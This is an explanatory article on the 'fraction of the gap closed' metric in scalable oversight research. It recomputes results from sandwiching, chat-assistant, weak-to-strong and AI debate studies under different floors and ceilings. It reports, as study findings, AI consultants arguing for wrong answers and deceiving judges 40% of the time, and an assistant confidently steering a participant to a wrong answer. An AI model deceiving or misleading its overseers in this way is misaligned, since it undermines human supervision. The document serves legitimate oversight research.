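# Measuring how much of the gap between novice and expert judges assistance closes

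## What the fraction of the gap closed measures

The fraction of the gap closed measures how much assistance improves someone's judgment, relative to how much improvement was possible. Researchers use it mainly in work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know or can do more than the people checking them. A typical experiment starts with a novice judge, either a person or a weaker model, that must decide whether an answer is right but lacks the knowledge, skill or information to do so reliably. The researchers measure how often the judge is correct alone, then how often it is correct with help, such as a chat assistant or a transcript of two AI systems arguing.

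Suppose a novice judge answers 60% of the questions correctly alone and 70% with help, and an expert answers 90% correctly. The help added 10 percentage points, which is a third of the 30-point gap between novice and expert. If the expert had scored 72%, the same 10 points would have brought the novice almost level.

Four quantities describe the situation. The floor, F, is the novice judge's score without assistance, or some other stated lower reference such as chance. The assisted score, A, is the same judge's score with the help under test. The ceiling, C, is the upper reference score, here the expert's. The gap, G, is the ceiling minus the floor. The fraction of the gap closed, R, is then

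R = (A − F) / (C − F)

In the example, R = (70 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 10/30 ≈ 0.33, so the help closed a third of the gap. An R of 0 means no gain over the floor, and an R of 1 means the assisted judge reached the ceiling.

The same 10 points are also a 17% improvement on the novice's own score (10/60) and a 25% cut in the novice's errors (10/40). The cut in errors equals R when the ceiling is 100%. The improvement on the novice's score does not depend on a ceiling, so it can look impressive whenever the floor is low.

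### Sandwiching

Interest in this kind of comparison goes back to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She wanted researchers to practise supervising models more capable than their supervisors, when no model yet outperformed all humans at open-ended tasks such as giving medical advice. But a model could already know more than some people and less than others. Cotra suggested a design she called sandwiching, which places the model between two such groups and looks for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. For instance, people who cannot program would try to get a coding model to perform as well as it does after training by software engineers.

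*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the three roles and reports a first experiment. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some crucial skill or knowledge. The model has most or all of what the task requires but does not reliably apply it, so it does significantly worse than the experts in straightforward tests. The experts have everything they need to oversee the task, and their evaluation is an upper bound on the quality of supervision.

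The experts take no part until the non-experts have finished. Non-experts may not ask them for help or consult material that experts wrote beforehand. They work with the model and revise their approach until they are convinced that the model performs well. The experts then check the result, and the researchers can improve the technique and run the cycle again.

This restriction copies the situation the research is meant to prepare for. Supervisors of a system that outperforms the best human specialists would have a capable but untrustworthy assistant and nobody to ask whether a given decision was correct. They could not use a technique that relied on expert advice along the way. In the experiment, researchers use the experts' judgments as an answer key so that they can find mistakes without waiting for the consequences.

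Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, restate the design with the same three roles and propose measuring a method's effect by the gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision. In the notation above, that is C − A, the part of the original gap still open. C − A alone does not show how much the method contributed, because it would also be small if the non-experts had been nearly as good as experts from the start. Dividing it by the original gap gives the share still open, (C − A) / (C − F), which equals 1 − R.

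Cotra's version compares the score of a model that non-experts have aligned with that of a model that experts have aligned. The 2022 experiment scored the human judges' answers, and it replaced the live experts with test questions that had known answers. Using such questions makes an experiment much cheaper, but, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves researchers without a direct measurement of the best attainable result, so they have to set the ceiling another way.

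### Kinds of ceiling

Four kinds of ceiling are common in this literature. An expert ceiling is the score of people who have the relevant skill or knowledge, measured in the study or taken from a published estimate. An informed-judge ceiling is the score of a judge who sees information the novice lacks, such as the full text of a story instead of a few quotations. A trained-model ceiling is the score a strong model reaches after training on correct labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses this ceiling for its "performance gap recovered" (PGR), which is the same ratio with a weak supervising model as the floor. The fourth ceiling is a perfect score of 100%, whether or not anyone can reach it.

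The choice of ceiling greatly affects R. If the floor is 60% and the assisted score is 70%, R is 0.50 with a ceiling of 80%, 0.33 with a ceiling of 90% and 0.25 with a ceiling of 100%, even though the judge and the help are the same. R is therefore almost impossible to interpret without knowing the ceiling.

### Values below 0 and above 1

R can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative when the assisted score is lower than the floor, which happens when the help misleads the judge or replaces something that worked better.

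In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to name the relevant conditions. Some participants consulted one of three large language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but the people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group managed 47%, according to *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, a news report on the study in The Decoder. With the models' own score as the ceiling, R is (34.5 − 47) / (94.9 − 47), or about −0.26 (computed here from the two sources). The true value is slightly lower because the assisted score was below 34.5%.

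The transcripts suggest that the help failed at several steps. Participants often left out symptoms, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and many participants then did not include that condition in their answer. The floor in this study is higher than an unaided one would be, because most of the control group searched the web. The −0.26 is therefore a comparison of chatbots with ordinary search, not evidence that people would have done better with no help.

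R rises above 1 when the assisted judge beats the ceiling. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose three written cases with or without ChatGPT-4o. Both groups could use websites and books. The students without the model put the correct diagnosis first in 32.4% of cases, and those with it did so in 77.5%. The model alone scored 71.6%. With that score as the ceiling, R is 45.1/39.2 = 1.15 (computed here). R could exceed 1 because the students had their own knowledge and could question the model's suggestions, so the model's solo score did not limit what they could achieve with it. With a perfect score as the ceiling, R is 0.67 (computed here).

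A ceiling set by a trained model can also be exceeded. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a small DeepSeek model to label training questions for a much larger one and tested the result on 500 competition mathematics problems. The small model, which set the floor, solved 57 problems (11.4%). The large model solved 98 (19.6%) after training on correct labels, which set the ceiling, and 109 (21.8%) after two-stage training on filtered labels from the models themselves (counts computed here). They report a PGR of 126.83%. The ceiling came from one way of training on correct answers, and a different procedure did somewhat better.

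If the ceiling lies below the floor, the denominator is negative and the sign of R flips, so a loss can look like a normal gain. This happened in the second of the three rheumatology cases, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. ChatGPT-4o put the right diagnosis first only 17.6% of the time and usually suggested a juvenile form of arthritis. The control group scored 55.9% and the assisted group 52.9%, which gives R = (−3.0) / (−38.3) = 0.08 (computed here). This suggests a small gain, although the assisted students did slightly worse.

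The assisted students had also answered this case before they saw the model's suggestions, and 73.5% were right. With that score as the floor, R rises to 0.37 (computed here), even though the measured harm is much larger. R has its ordinary meaning only when the ceiling is above the floor, and it is undefined when the two are equal.

### What rescaling does to the fraction

R stays the same if all three scores undergo the same linear rescaling. Replace every score X by aX + b, where a is any number except zero. The constant b cancels in both differences, and a cancels between the numerator and the denominator:

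R′ = [(aA + b) − (aF + b)] / [(aC + b) − (aF + b)] = a(A − F) / a(C − F) = R

The usual correction for guessing is a rescaling of this kind. On questions with two options, a judge who guesses gets 50%. The correction maps 50% to 0 and leaves 100% unchanged, so scores of 60%, 70% and 90% become 20%, 40% and 80%. The raw gain doubles from 10 points to 20, and the improvement relative to the novice's own score rises from 17% to 100%, but R is still 0.33 (20/60).

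Computing PGR from error rates instead of accuracies gives the same value, since an error rate is 100% minus an accuracy, so readers can compare the two directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper on training strong models with weak supervision, defines PGR as the reduction in a measure of error that the weakly supervised model achieves, divided by the reduction that the ceiling model achieves.

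Two operations that resemble this one do alter R. The first is using chance as the floor, which replaces F but leaves A and C unchanged. In the two-option example, this raises R from 0.33 to (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.50. Part of that 0.50 comes from the novice's unaided performance, which was already 10 points above chance. The second is a nonlinear transformation. Medical trials often report odds ratios, and on the log-odds scale the original F, A and C give an R of 0.25.

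### When the fraction changes a comparison

Often researchers compare two kinds of assistance on the same task, with the same floor and the same ceiling. Call the assisted scores A₁ and A₂. The difference between the two fractions is

R₂ − R₁ = (A₂ − A₁) / (C − F)

As long as the ceiling is above the floor, the difference in R between two methods has the same sign as the difference in their raw accuracy, so R and accuracy rank methods in the same order whichever ceiling is used. If one kind of help raises the novice's accuracy from 60% to 70% and another raises it to 75%, the fractions are 0.33 and 0.50 with the expert's 90% as the ceiling, and 0.25 and 0.375 with a perfect score as the ceiling. Either way, the second kind closes one and a half times as much of the gap.

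Normalizing makes a difference only when the floor or the ceiling varies, that is, in comparisons across tasks, judges or studies. The results of Zhou and colleagues show how. They built a system that asks a user simple closed questions about the website they want and then writes a requirements document. They scored the document by the share of the user's actual requirements it met. They tested the system on 37 websites, with a language model playing the user, and compared it with an ordinary free-form conversation.

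| Model writing the document | Free-form conversation (F) | Structured questions (A) | Gain | Relative improvement | R, perfect score as ceiling (computed here) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.359 | 0.554 | 0.195 | 54% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 0.503 | 0.670 | 0.167 | 33% | 0.34 |

The structured questions helped more with Gemini 2.5 Pro as measured by raw gain and relative improvement. They helped slightly more with GPT-5, which started higher and had less room to improve, as measured by R. Both orderings are correct because raw gain measures how many additional requirements the documents met, while R measures how much of the shortfall disappeared. A difference of 0.04 on 37 websites would in any case be weak evidence for a ranking.

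The fraction also depends on the choice of floor. Zhou and colleagues tested coding tools that write the document without asking the user anything, which scored 0.464 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.481 with GPT-5. Using those scores as the floors gives fractions of 0.17 and 0.36 (computed here), which turns the near tie into a twofold difference.

Dividing by the gap puts results from different tasks on one scale, but it does not make their ceilings equivalent. Getting halfway to a specialist's score and getting halfway to a perfect score both give an R of 0.5, but the first is much easier on a task where specialists often err. When the gap is narrow, ordinary sampling error in any of the three scores changes R a lot.

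## The first sandwiching experiment: chat-assisted non-experts in 2022

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published their experiment on 4 November 2022. They wanted to know whether existing tests and an existing chat assistant met the conditions of Cotra's sandwiching proposal, which were that careful people do badly on the test without help and much better once they can talk to the model. They deliberately kept the method simple, letting participants chat with the assistant however they liked and then pick an answer.

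### Tasks and participants

One set of questions came from MMLU, a test in 57 subjects that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Each question has four options. Some questions need only school mathematics, while others come from practice papers for professional exams in law or medicine. Participants had no time limit, but when they worked alone they could not search the web.

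The other set came from *QuALITY* (2021), a reading test by Pang, Parrish and colleagues. Its questions are about long stories and articles, and also have four options. The question writers earned bonuses for questions that people could not answer by skimming. A text normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes per question, so participants were short of time rather than knowledge. The assistant had the whole text in its conversation.

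The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model trained with human feedback to be helpful in conversation. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five participants for each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

After each answer, the interface showed the correct one. This departs from sandwiching, which gives non-experts no such feedback. Bowman and colleagues accepted the compromise so that participants could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. The effect on the scores seems to have been small. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, and three of the eight participants in the final results did not improve. Any skill they gained would also have helped them on the unassisted questions, which came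 later, and so would have raised the floor and lowered R.

On MMLU, participants learned to trust the assistant's facts more than its arithmetic. Many checked its consistency by asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question and resetting the conversation in between. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the text to check them.

### Three versions of the fraction

Alone, the average participant answered 57.2% of the MMLU questions and 48.6% of the QuALITY questions correctly. With the assistant, the average participant answered 75.4% and 76.8% correctly. The model alone scored at best 65.6% and 66.9%. For experts, Bowman and colleagues cite published estimates of 90.0% and 93.5%. They do not report R, but these accuracies are enough to calculate it.

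| Task | Who answers | Ceiling | F | A | C | R (computed here) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Average individual | Expert estimate | 57.2 | 75.4 | 90.0 | 0.55 |
| QuALITY | Average individual | Expert estimate | 48.6 | 76.8 | 93.5 | 0.63 |
| MMLU | Group vote | Expert estimate | 66.0 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 0.50 |
| QuALITY | Group vote | Expert estimate | 50.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 | 0.83 |
| MMLU | Average individual | Best model result | 57.2 | 75.4 | 65.6 | 2.2 |
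| QuALITY | Average individual | Best model result | 48.6 | 76.8 | 66.9 | 1.5 |

For individuals with an expert ceiling, the assistant closed a little over half of the gap on MMLU and somewhat more on QuALITY.

The group vote combines the answers of four participants. Each participant stated their confidence on a five-point scale from 25%, a pure guess, to 100%. The researchers counted 100% as 99% and split the remaining probability equally among the other three options. For each option, they multiplied the four participants' probabilities, and they took the option with the highest product. Under this rule, one person who is certain of option B outvotes three who favour option A with 42% confidence. When calculated from group votes, R measures how much the assistant adds for people who can already pool what they know.

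Pooling lowered R on MMLU and raised it on QuALITY. On MMLU, it raised the unassisted score by 8.8 points and the assisted score by only 2.6. On QuALITY, it raised the unassisted score by 1.4 points and the assisted score by 9.2. A likely reason for the MMLU result is that people know different things, so a vote supplies some of the missing knowledge without an assistant. Confidence may also have mattered, since the vote depends on it. With the assistant, the average mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy rose from 6 points to 12 on MMLU but fell from 17 to 7 on QuALITY.

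A group with a high R can still be overconfident. The assisted vote reached maximum confidence on 84 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. On QuALITY, it reached maximum confidence on 89 questions, and 88% of those answers were correct. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not reliable enough for high-stakes use.

### The model as the ceiling

With the model's own score as the ceiling, R shows whether the participants added anything to what the model could do alone, rather than how far they progressed towards an expert. If R is below 1, letting the model answer alone would be better. Values of 2.2 and 1.5 mean that the participants were catching some of the model's mistakes, or drawing out knowledge that it did not use when it answered by itself.

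How far R exceeds 1 is much less informative. The assisted participants beat the best model result by 9.8 points on MMLU and 9.9 on QuALITY, but R is higher on MMLU because the unassisted participants there were only 8.4 points behind the model, compared with 18.3 on QuALITY.

The model's score also depended on how the researchers prompted it. For the best result, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and gave the answer from the attempt that a separate model scored highest. On MMLU, the prompt also included five example questions with their answers. Given only the question, the model scored 57.2% on MMLU, the same as the unassisted participants, so the gap is zero and R is undefined. If the group vote is used as the floor, R is negative even though the assistant improved the vote by 12 points. The unassisted vote on MMLU was 66.0%, slightly above the model's best score of 65.6%, so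 R is 12.0 / (−0.4) = −30 (computed here).

Assistants soon became strong enough to outscore the people they helped, reversing the earlier order. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people high-school mathematics questions from MMLU. Participants scored 41% alone and 70% with GPT-4o, which scored 85% by itself, so R with the model as ceiling was 0.66 (computed here). According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, frontier models now meet or exceed the human baseline on MMLU. The best models therefore no longer fall between non-experts and experts on this test.

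### Who counts as a non-expert

The published results cover only four of the five participants on each task. On MMLU, the omitted participant answered 84% of questions correctly without the assistant, compared with 57% for the other four. On QuALITY, the omitted participant scored 89% without the assistant, compared with 49% for the others. Both did better than the model's best result.

Bowman and colleagues excluded these two people because sandwiching needs non-experts who lack something the model can provide. They could not completely rule out cheating, but their other contact with the pair suggested unusual talents for trivia and speed-reading. Although the exclusion fits the experiment's purpose, it means the researchers used the same scores to choose the floor group and to set the floor.

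Including all five participants would raise the floor to (4 × 57.2 + 84) / 5 = 62.6% on MMLU and to 56.7% on QuALITY (both computed here). The gaps to the expert estimates would shrink from 32.8 to 27.4 points on MMLU and from 44.9 to 36.8 points on QuALITY.

R for all five also requires the assisted scores of the two excluded participants, which Bowman and colleagues do not report. Combining the new floors with the published assisted scores gives 0.47 and 0.55, but that compares five people without help to four people with it. In effect, it assumes that the assistant dragged the two strongest participants down to the average of the others. Other assumptions give different results:

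| Assumed assisted score of the excluded participant | R on MMLU, all five (computed here) | R on QuALITY, all five (computed here) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the other four (75.4 and 76.8) | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| No change from working alone (84 and 89) | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Equal to the expert estimate (90.0 and 93.5) | 0.57 | 0.64 |

If the assistant did not make the excluded participants worse, the exclusion had little effect on the individual fractions. The group's R is the sum of everyone's gains divided by the sum of everyone's gaps:

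R = Σ(Aᵢ − Fᵢ) / Σ(C − Fᵢ)

This is an average of the individual fractions, weighted by each person's gap. The excluded MMLU participant was 6 points below the expert estimate, while the others were 32.8 points below it on average, so that participant would have a weight of 6 / (4 × 32.8 + 6), or about 4%. The excluded QuALITY participant would have a weight of about 2%.

The group vote is probably far more sensitive. If a vote of all five had only matched its best member, the unassisted scores would have been 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, higher than the 78.0% and 86.0% that the other four achieved with the assistant. Almost no gap would have been left to close. The actual five-person votes could have differed, since they depend on each person's answers and stated confidence.

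Bowman and colleagues call the selection effect "real but unavoidable" and note that this makes it harder to observe cases where the assistant fails to help. The excluded participants were the most likely to provide such cases, because someone who is right 84% of the time has little to gain from a model that is right 66% of the time and may lose accuracy by trusting it. The fractions of 0.55 and 0.63 therefore apply to people already known to do poorly alone.

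The floor varies widely even among people without specialist training. Bowman and colleagues knew of no other human scores on MMLU, but Hendrycks and colleagues had reported 34.5% for unspecialized workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Using that score as the floor would raise R on MMLU from 0.55 to 0.74 (computed here). The increase would be spurious because it would come from the difference between two groups of people, not from the assistant.

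When Pang and colleagues gave crowdworkers 45 seconds with each QuALITY text, average accuracy was 48.2%, almost the same as Bowman's participants achieved in five minutes. The crowdworkers earned a bonus for each correct answer, and their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. The people and questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that practised and better-motivated participants could also have set a higher floor in the 2022 experiment. A floor of 58.4% would reduce R on QuALITY from 0.63 to 0.52 (computed here).

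### Where the expert scores come from

The 90.0% expert accuracy on MMLU is an estimate, and nobody took the test to produce it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8% from the results of real exams. Where they could, they used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile, such as roughly 87% on the US medical licensing exams. For exams without such data, they made an educated guess.

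Bowman and colleagues describe the figure as the hypothesized performance of a committee of experts. No single person is likely to be at the 95th percentile in all 57 subjects. The R of 0.55 therefore compares one person answering questions from every field with an imagined group of specialists who each answer only questions in their own field. The group vote is a closer match because it also involves several people, but the four voters lack specialist knowledge.

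An error of a few points in the estimated expert score would noticeably change R. For individuals on MMLU, R would be 0.65 if experts would really score 85% and 0.48 if they would score 95% (both computed here).

Errors in the test limit how high an expert can score. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 5,700 of the questions by hand and estimated that 6.49% of the full test contains errors, including wrong answers in the key and questions with several correct options. An expert who answered every sound question correctly and missed every faulty one would score about 93.5%. The estimate of 90% is therefore only about 3.5 points below the practical maximum, and a perfect score would be an unrealistic ceiling. The error rate also varies widely by subject, and was 57% among the virology questions they checked.

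The ceiling for QuALITY was measured, unlike the one for MMLU. Pang and colleagues took 367 questions about 20 texts and had three new readers answer each one with no time limit. The majority answer matched the answer key 93.5% of the time. The readers were crowdworkers who had passed a reading test that about 70% of applicants failed, but they had no special expertise in the texts.

Bowman and colleagues list this score under "Expert Human", but it is an informed-judge ceiling. The main advantage of Pang's readers over the 2022 participants was time to read the whole text. The R of 0.63 on QuALITY therefore measures how well a conversation with the assistant replaced that reading. On MMLU, where R was 0.55, the assistant had to replace years of study in a subject, so the two similar values represent quite different achievements.

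The 93.5% is also a group's score. The fraction of 0.83 comes from comparing it with another group's score, although the 2022 vote had four members instead of three and took their confidence into account. For individuals, a better ceiling is 91.2%, the rate at which single readers agreed with the answer key while Pang and colleagues were building the test. Using it raises R from 0.63 to 0.66 (computed here). The 91.2% is probably slightly too high, because those readers' own answers helped determine the key.

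Both ceilings were borrowed, so no expert answered the questions used in 2022. If the 100 assisted questions were by chance easier than average, A would rise but C would not change. The unassisted questions were a separate sample, so chance differences in their difficulty could affect F independently. With only 100 questions in each sample, these differences could be large enough to matter.

Without experts, the experiment also lacked a check that the full sandwiching design includes. An expert can examine a conversation to find out why an answer is wrong, which an answer key can't show. In one example that Bowman and colleagues reproduce, a participant had to say which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant asked about individual options in separate conversations, a recommended way to expose the assistant's mistakes. The assistant confidently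 rejected the correct answer, authoritarian leadership, and praised democratic leadership, which the participant then chose.

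## Debate studies on reading comprehension: how the ceiling changes the result

Researchers have also used QuALITY to test debate, in which two informed parties argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems to be truthful. They reasoned that an equally capable opponent can expose a debater's lies, so honest debaters should win if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

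The 2022 participants had five minutes with each text. In the debate experiments described here, the debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees only the question, two possible answers, the arguments and any short passages the debaters quote. Hiding the story lowers the judge's accuracy without assistance and forces the judge to rely on the debaters. In earlier experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, judges could skim the text for 90 seconds, and one or two turns of debate did not significantly improve their accuracy.

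The design also offers a natural informed-judge ceiling, the score of a similar judge who has read the story. The gap is then how much reading the story improves the judge's score, and R is the share of that improvement that the debate provides. However, such experiments reveal little about judges who can read everything but reason less well than the debaters.

Two studies made this design well known. Neither measured the ceiling for the human judges it tested, so each had to estimate one or take one from another source.

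### Human debaters and an estimated ceiling

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its student debate team, as both debaters and judges. The questions were about old science-fiction stories and came from the harder half of QuALITY, made up of questions that most readers answered wrongly when given 45 seconds. The judge chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation. After every round the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or continued for a small score penalty. On average the debaters revealed 3.5% of the story.

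The comparison condition was consultancy, in which one informed party argues for an assigned answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong. Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, and the set of participants changed in the meantime.

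To estimate the ceiling, Michael and colleagues started from the 89% accuracy that Pang and colleagues had reported for people who read the full text of the harder questions. They expected a higher figure for their own questions because they had kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. They therefore asked the debaters to rate the official answer after each debate, on a five-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The debaters chose the midpoint, "totally ambiguous", 10% of the time and the two lowest ratings 3% of the time. Counting the remaining 87% as right and each ambiguous question as half right gives about 92%, and the published estimate is about 92.5%.

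This estimate of the ceiling reflects the quality of the questions more than anyone's reading. It assumes that an informed judge never errs on a sound question, which pushes the estimate up. It also counts every faulty question as a loss, which pushes it down, because a reader can often guess what the question writer had in mind. The two best judges beat the estimated ceiling by being right in all 36 of their debates, but they were picked from 19, so that could be luck.

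The study has no score for unaided judges, so the obvious floor is chance, 50%. R is then (84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50) = 0.80 for debate and 24 / 42.5 = 0.56 for consultancy (both computed here). Sampling error in the debate score alone gives a 95% range of roughly 0.66 to 0.94 for the debate R (computed here, treating the debates as independent).

Judges working alone may not have scored at chance. The wording of a question, the style of the two answers and the conventions of the genre can all hint at the right answer. Before the debates, the judges' stated probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases, so they felt they knew very little. But someone who leans only slightly towards one answer may still be right more than half the time when forced to choose. In a later study of similar questions, people scored 60% without help. With 60% as the floor, R would be 0.74 for debate and 0.43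 for consultancy (computed here). The people and questions differed between the studies, so these values show only how much the floor could matter.

### AI debaters with human and model judges

The 60% comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and colleagues. They replaced the human debaters with language models and tested both people and models as judges. In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and the consultants. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy of the model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds with a 900-word limit. A simple program checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified.

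Khan and colleagues chose their questions strictly. They required that:

- every untimed reader had answered correctly and found the question unambiguous
- fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds had answered correctly
- the answer depended on more than a sentence or two of the story.

They also used each story only once with human judges, so that nobody could carry over knowledge from an earlier debate. This left 200 usable questions, of which 47 made up the final human test.

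The researchers also selected the judges. Thirty people practised on easier questions with feedback and then judged 24 hard questions without it. The researchers removed the quarter who agreed least with the others and anyone who wrote poor explanations, which left 21. They did not use the correct answers to select judges, because overseers of a superhuman system would not have them. They later found that ranking the judges by accuracy gave almost the same order.

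This experiment excluded its weakest judges, whereas the 2022 sandwiching experiment excluded its strongest participants. The fractions of the gap closed therefore apply to people who are already good at judging. Dropping weak judges probably raised the assisted score more than the floor, because skill at weighing arguments helps little without a transcript.

| Judge | Alone (F) | With consultancy | With debate | With the full story (C) |
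|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | Not measured |
| Model | 48% | 54% | 75.6% | 92.5% |

The human floor comes from a separate experiment with 24 other questions, so it could be a few points off if those questions were unusually easy or hard.

Consultancy raised the human score by 18 points but the model score by only 6. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which also hid a story from the judge, argues that a single adviser is weak because the judge does not learn how strong the other answer is, cannot compare arguments side by side, and is easier to exploit when no opponent objects. The mistakes Khan and colleagues examined fit this account. In 74% of the wrong judgments after consultancy, the human judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer.

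Poor choice of quotations by the debater with the correct answer contributed to 67% of the wrong judgments after debate, more than any other problem. Much of the remaining gap was therefore due to the debaters, and better ones might have closed more of it with the same judges.

Both studies told the consultant which answer to defend. Under open consultancy, a variant that later experiments tested, the consultant chooses.

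### One gain measured against three ceilings

Debate added 28 points for human judges and 27.6 for model judges. Khan and colleagues report the fraction of the gap closed only for the models, whose ceiling they measured. On a larger set of 400 questions, they found that debate recovered about 60% of the performance gap. The scores in the table above give 62% (27.6 / 44.5, computed here).

For human judges, they cite the 89% from Pang and colleagues. With that ceiling, R is 28 / 29 = 0.97 (computed here), which suggests that people learned almost as much from the debates as they could have from reading the story. Model judges appear to have learned less than two-thirds as much from the same debates as they could have from the story.

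The next table applies each ceiling to both kinds of judge. All the fractions are computed here.

| Ceiling | Human, debate | Human, consultancy | Model, debate | Model, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89%, human readers of the harder questions | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 92.5%, model judge with the story | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| 100%, perfect score | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

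About a third of the difference between 0.97 and 0.62 comes from using a different ceiling for each judge. With a ceiling of 92.5% for both, the values are 0.86 and 0.62. The rest comes from the floors. People started 12 points higher, so the same gain closed a larger share of a smaller gap.

The 89% is a poor ceiling for this experiment. Like the 93.5% that Pang and colleagues found for QuALITY as a whole, it comes from a majority vote on questions with four options. The debate judges had only two options, and saw only questions that every earlier untimed reader had answered correctly. Both differences should make the task easier for someone with the story. A majority vote is usually more accurate than one reader, which tends to raise the figure, but Khan and colleagues expected 89% to be a lower bound on informed human performance.

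A perfect score is probably too high a ceiling. The original readers scored 100% only because the researchers kept just the questions that those readers all answered correctly. Each question had only three or five readers, according to Michael and colleagues, so some questions must have been kept by luck, and new readers would get a few of them wrong.

Other results from Khan and colleagues confirm that 89% was not the limit. Across several smaller experiments they ran before the main one, with different questions and debater settings, the accuracy of human judges who read finished debates ranged from 86% to 92%. In the main experiment, combining the answers of up to six judges, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. None of these judges had read the story. The combined answers are in one respect the fairer comparison, because the 89% is also a group's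 score, and they give an R of at least 35 / 29 = 1.2 (computed here, with the individual floor of 60%).

The human result is very sensitive to the ceiling because the assisted score is only one point below the 89% ceiling. Raising the ceiling to 90% doubles that gap and lowers R from 0.97 to 0.93. Errors in the floor have little effect with the 89% ceiling, since R would still be 0.97 or 0.96 if the true human floor were 55% or 65% instead of 60%. With a perfect score as the ceiling, the same two floors give 0.73 and 0.66 (all computed here).

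Debate closed at least 70% of the gap for the human judges, apart from sampling error, because the ceiling cannot exceed 100% and R would be 0.70 at that ceiling. Even this minimum is above the 0.62 that the model judge reached against its own measured ceiling. It is not safe to say that debate closed "almost all of the gap" for the human judges. R exceeds 0.9 only if informed readers would score below about 91% on these questions (computed here), and the evidence suggests they would score higher.

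The advantage of debate over consultancy also holds under every ceiling. The ceiling cancels when one fraction is divided by the other:

R(debate) / R(consultancy) = (88 − 60) / (78 − 60) = 1.56

With human judges, debate closed about 1.5 times as much of the gap as consultancy did, and with model judges it closed 4.6 times as much (both ratios computed here). These ratios still depend on the floor.

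The choice of ceiling affects the 2023 results in the same way. With chance as the floor, R for debates between people is 0.87 with a ceiling of 89% and 0.68 with a ceiling of 100%. R for consultancy is 0.62 and 0.48 with the same ceilings (all values computed here). Debate has the higher R with either ceiling, but the share of the gap it closes could be reported as nearly nine-tenths or about two-thirds.

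### Controversial claims without an informed judge

Michael and colleagues list as a limitation of their study that readers have no opinion about an unfamiliar story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested people who did have opinions. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One concerned whether homemade masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical ones. From 650 survey respondents, they chose 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics.

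Each judge first marked a claim as true or false, then went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The models could cite web pages that the judge did not see, including unreliable ones. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

This before-and-after design provides a better floor than either story study because the same person answers the same question both times. Its weakness is that people may stick to their first answer.

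| Judges | Debate, before → after | R | Consultancy, before → after | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 0.19 | 61.4% → 60.0% | −0.04 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 0.19 | 63.4% → 56.0% | −0.20 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 0.18 | 59.3% → 64.3% | 0.12 |

The fractions here use a perfect score as the ceiling. They help interpret the 15.2-point advantage of debate over consultancy that Rahman and colleagues emphasize for judges with mainstream views. Debate helped both groups about equally, but its advantage over consultancy was larger in the mainstream group because consultancy made those judges worse.

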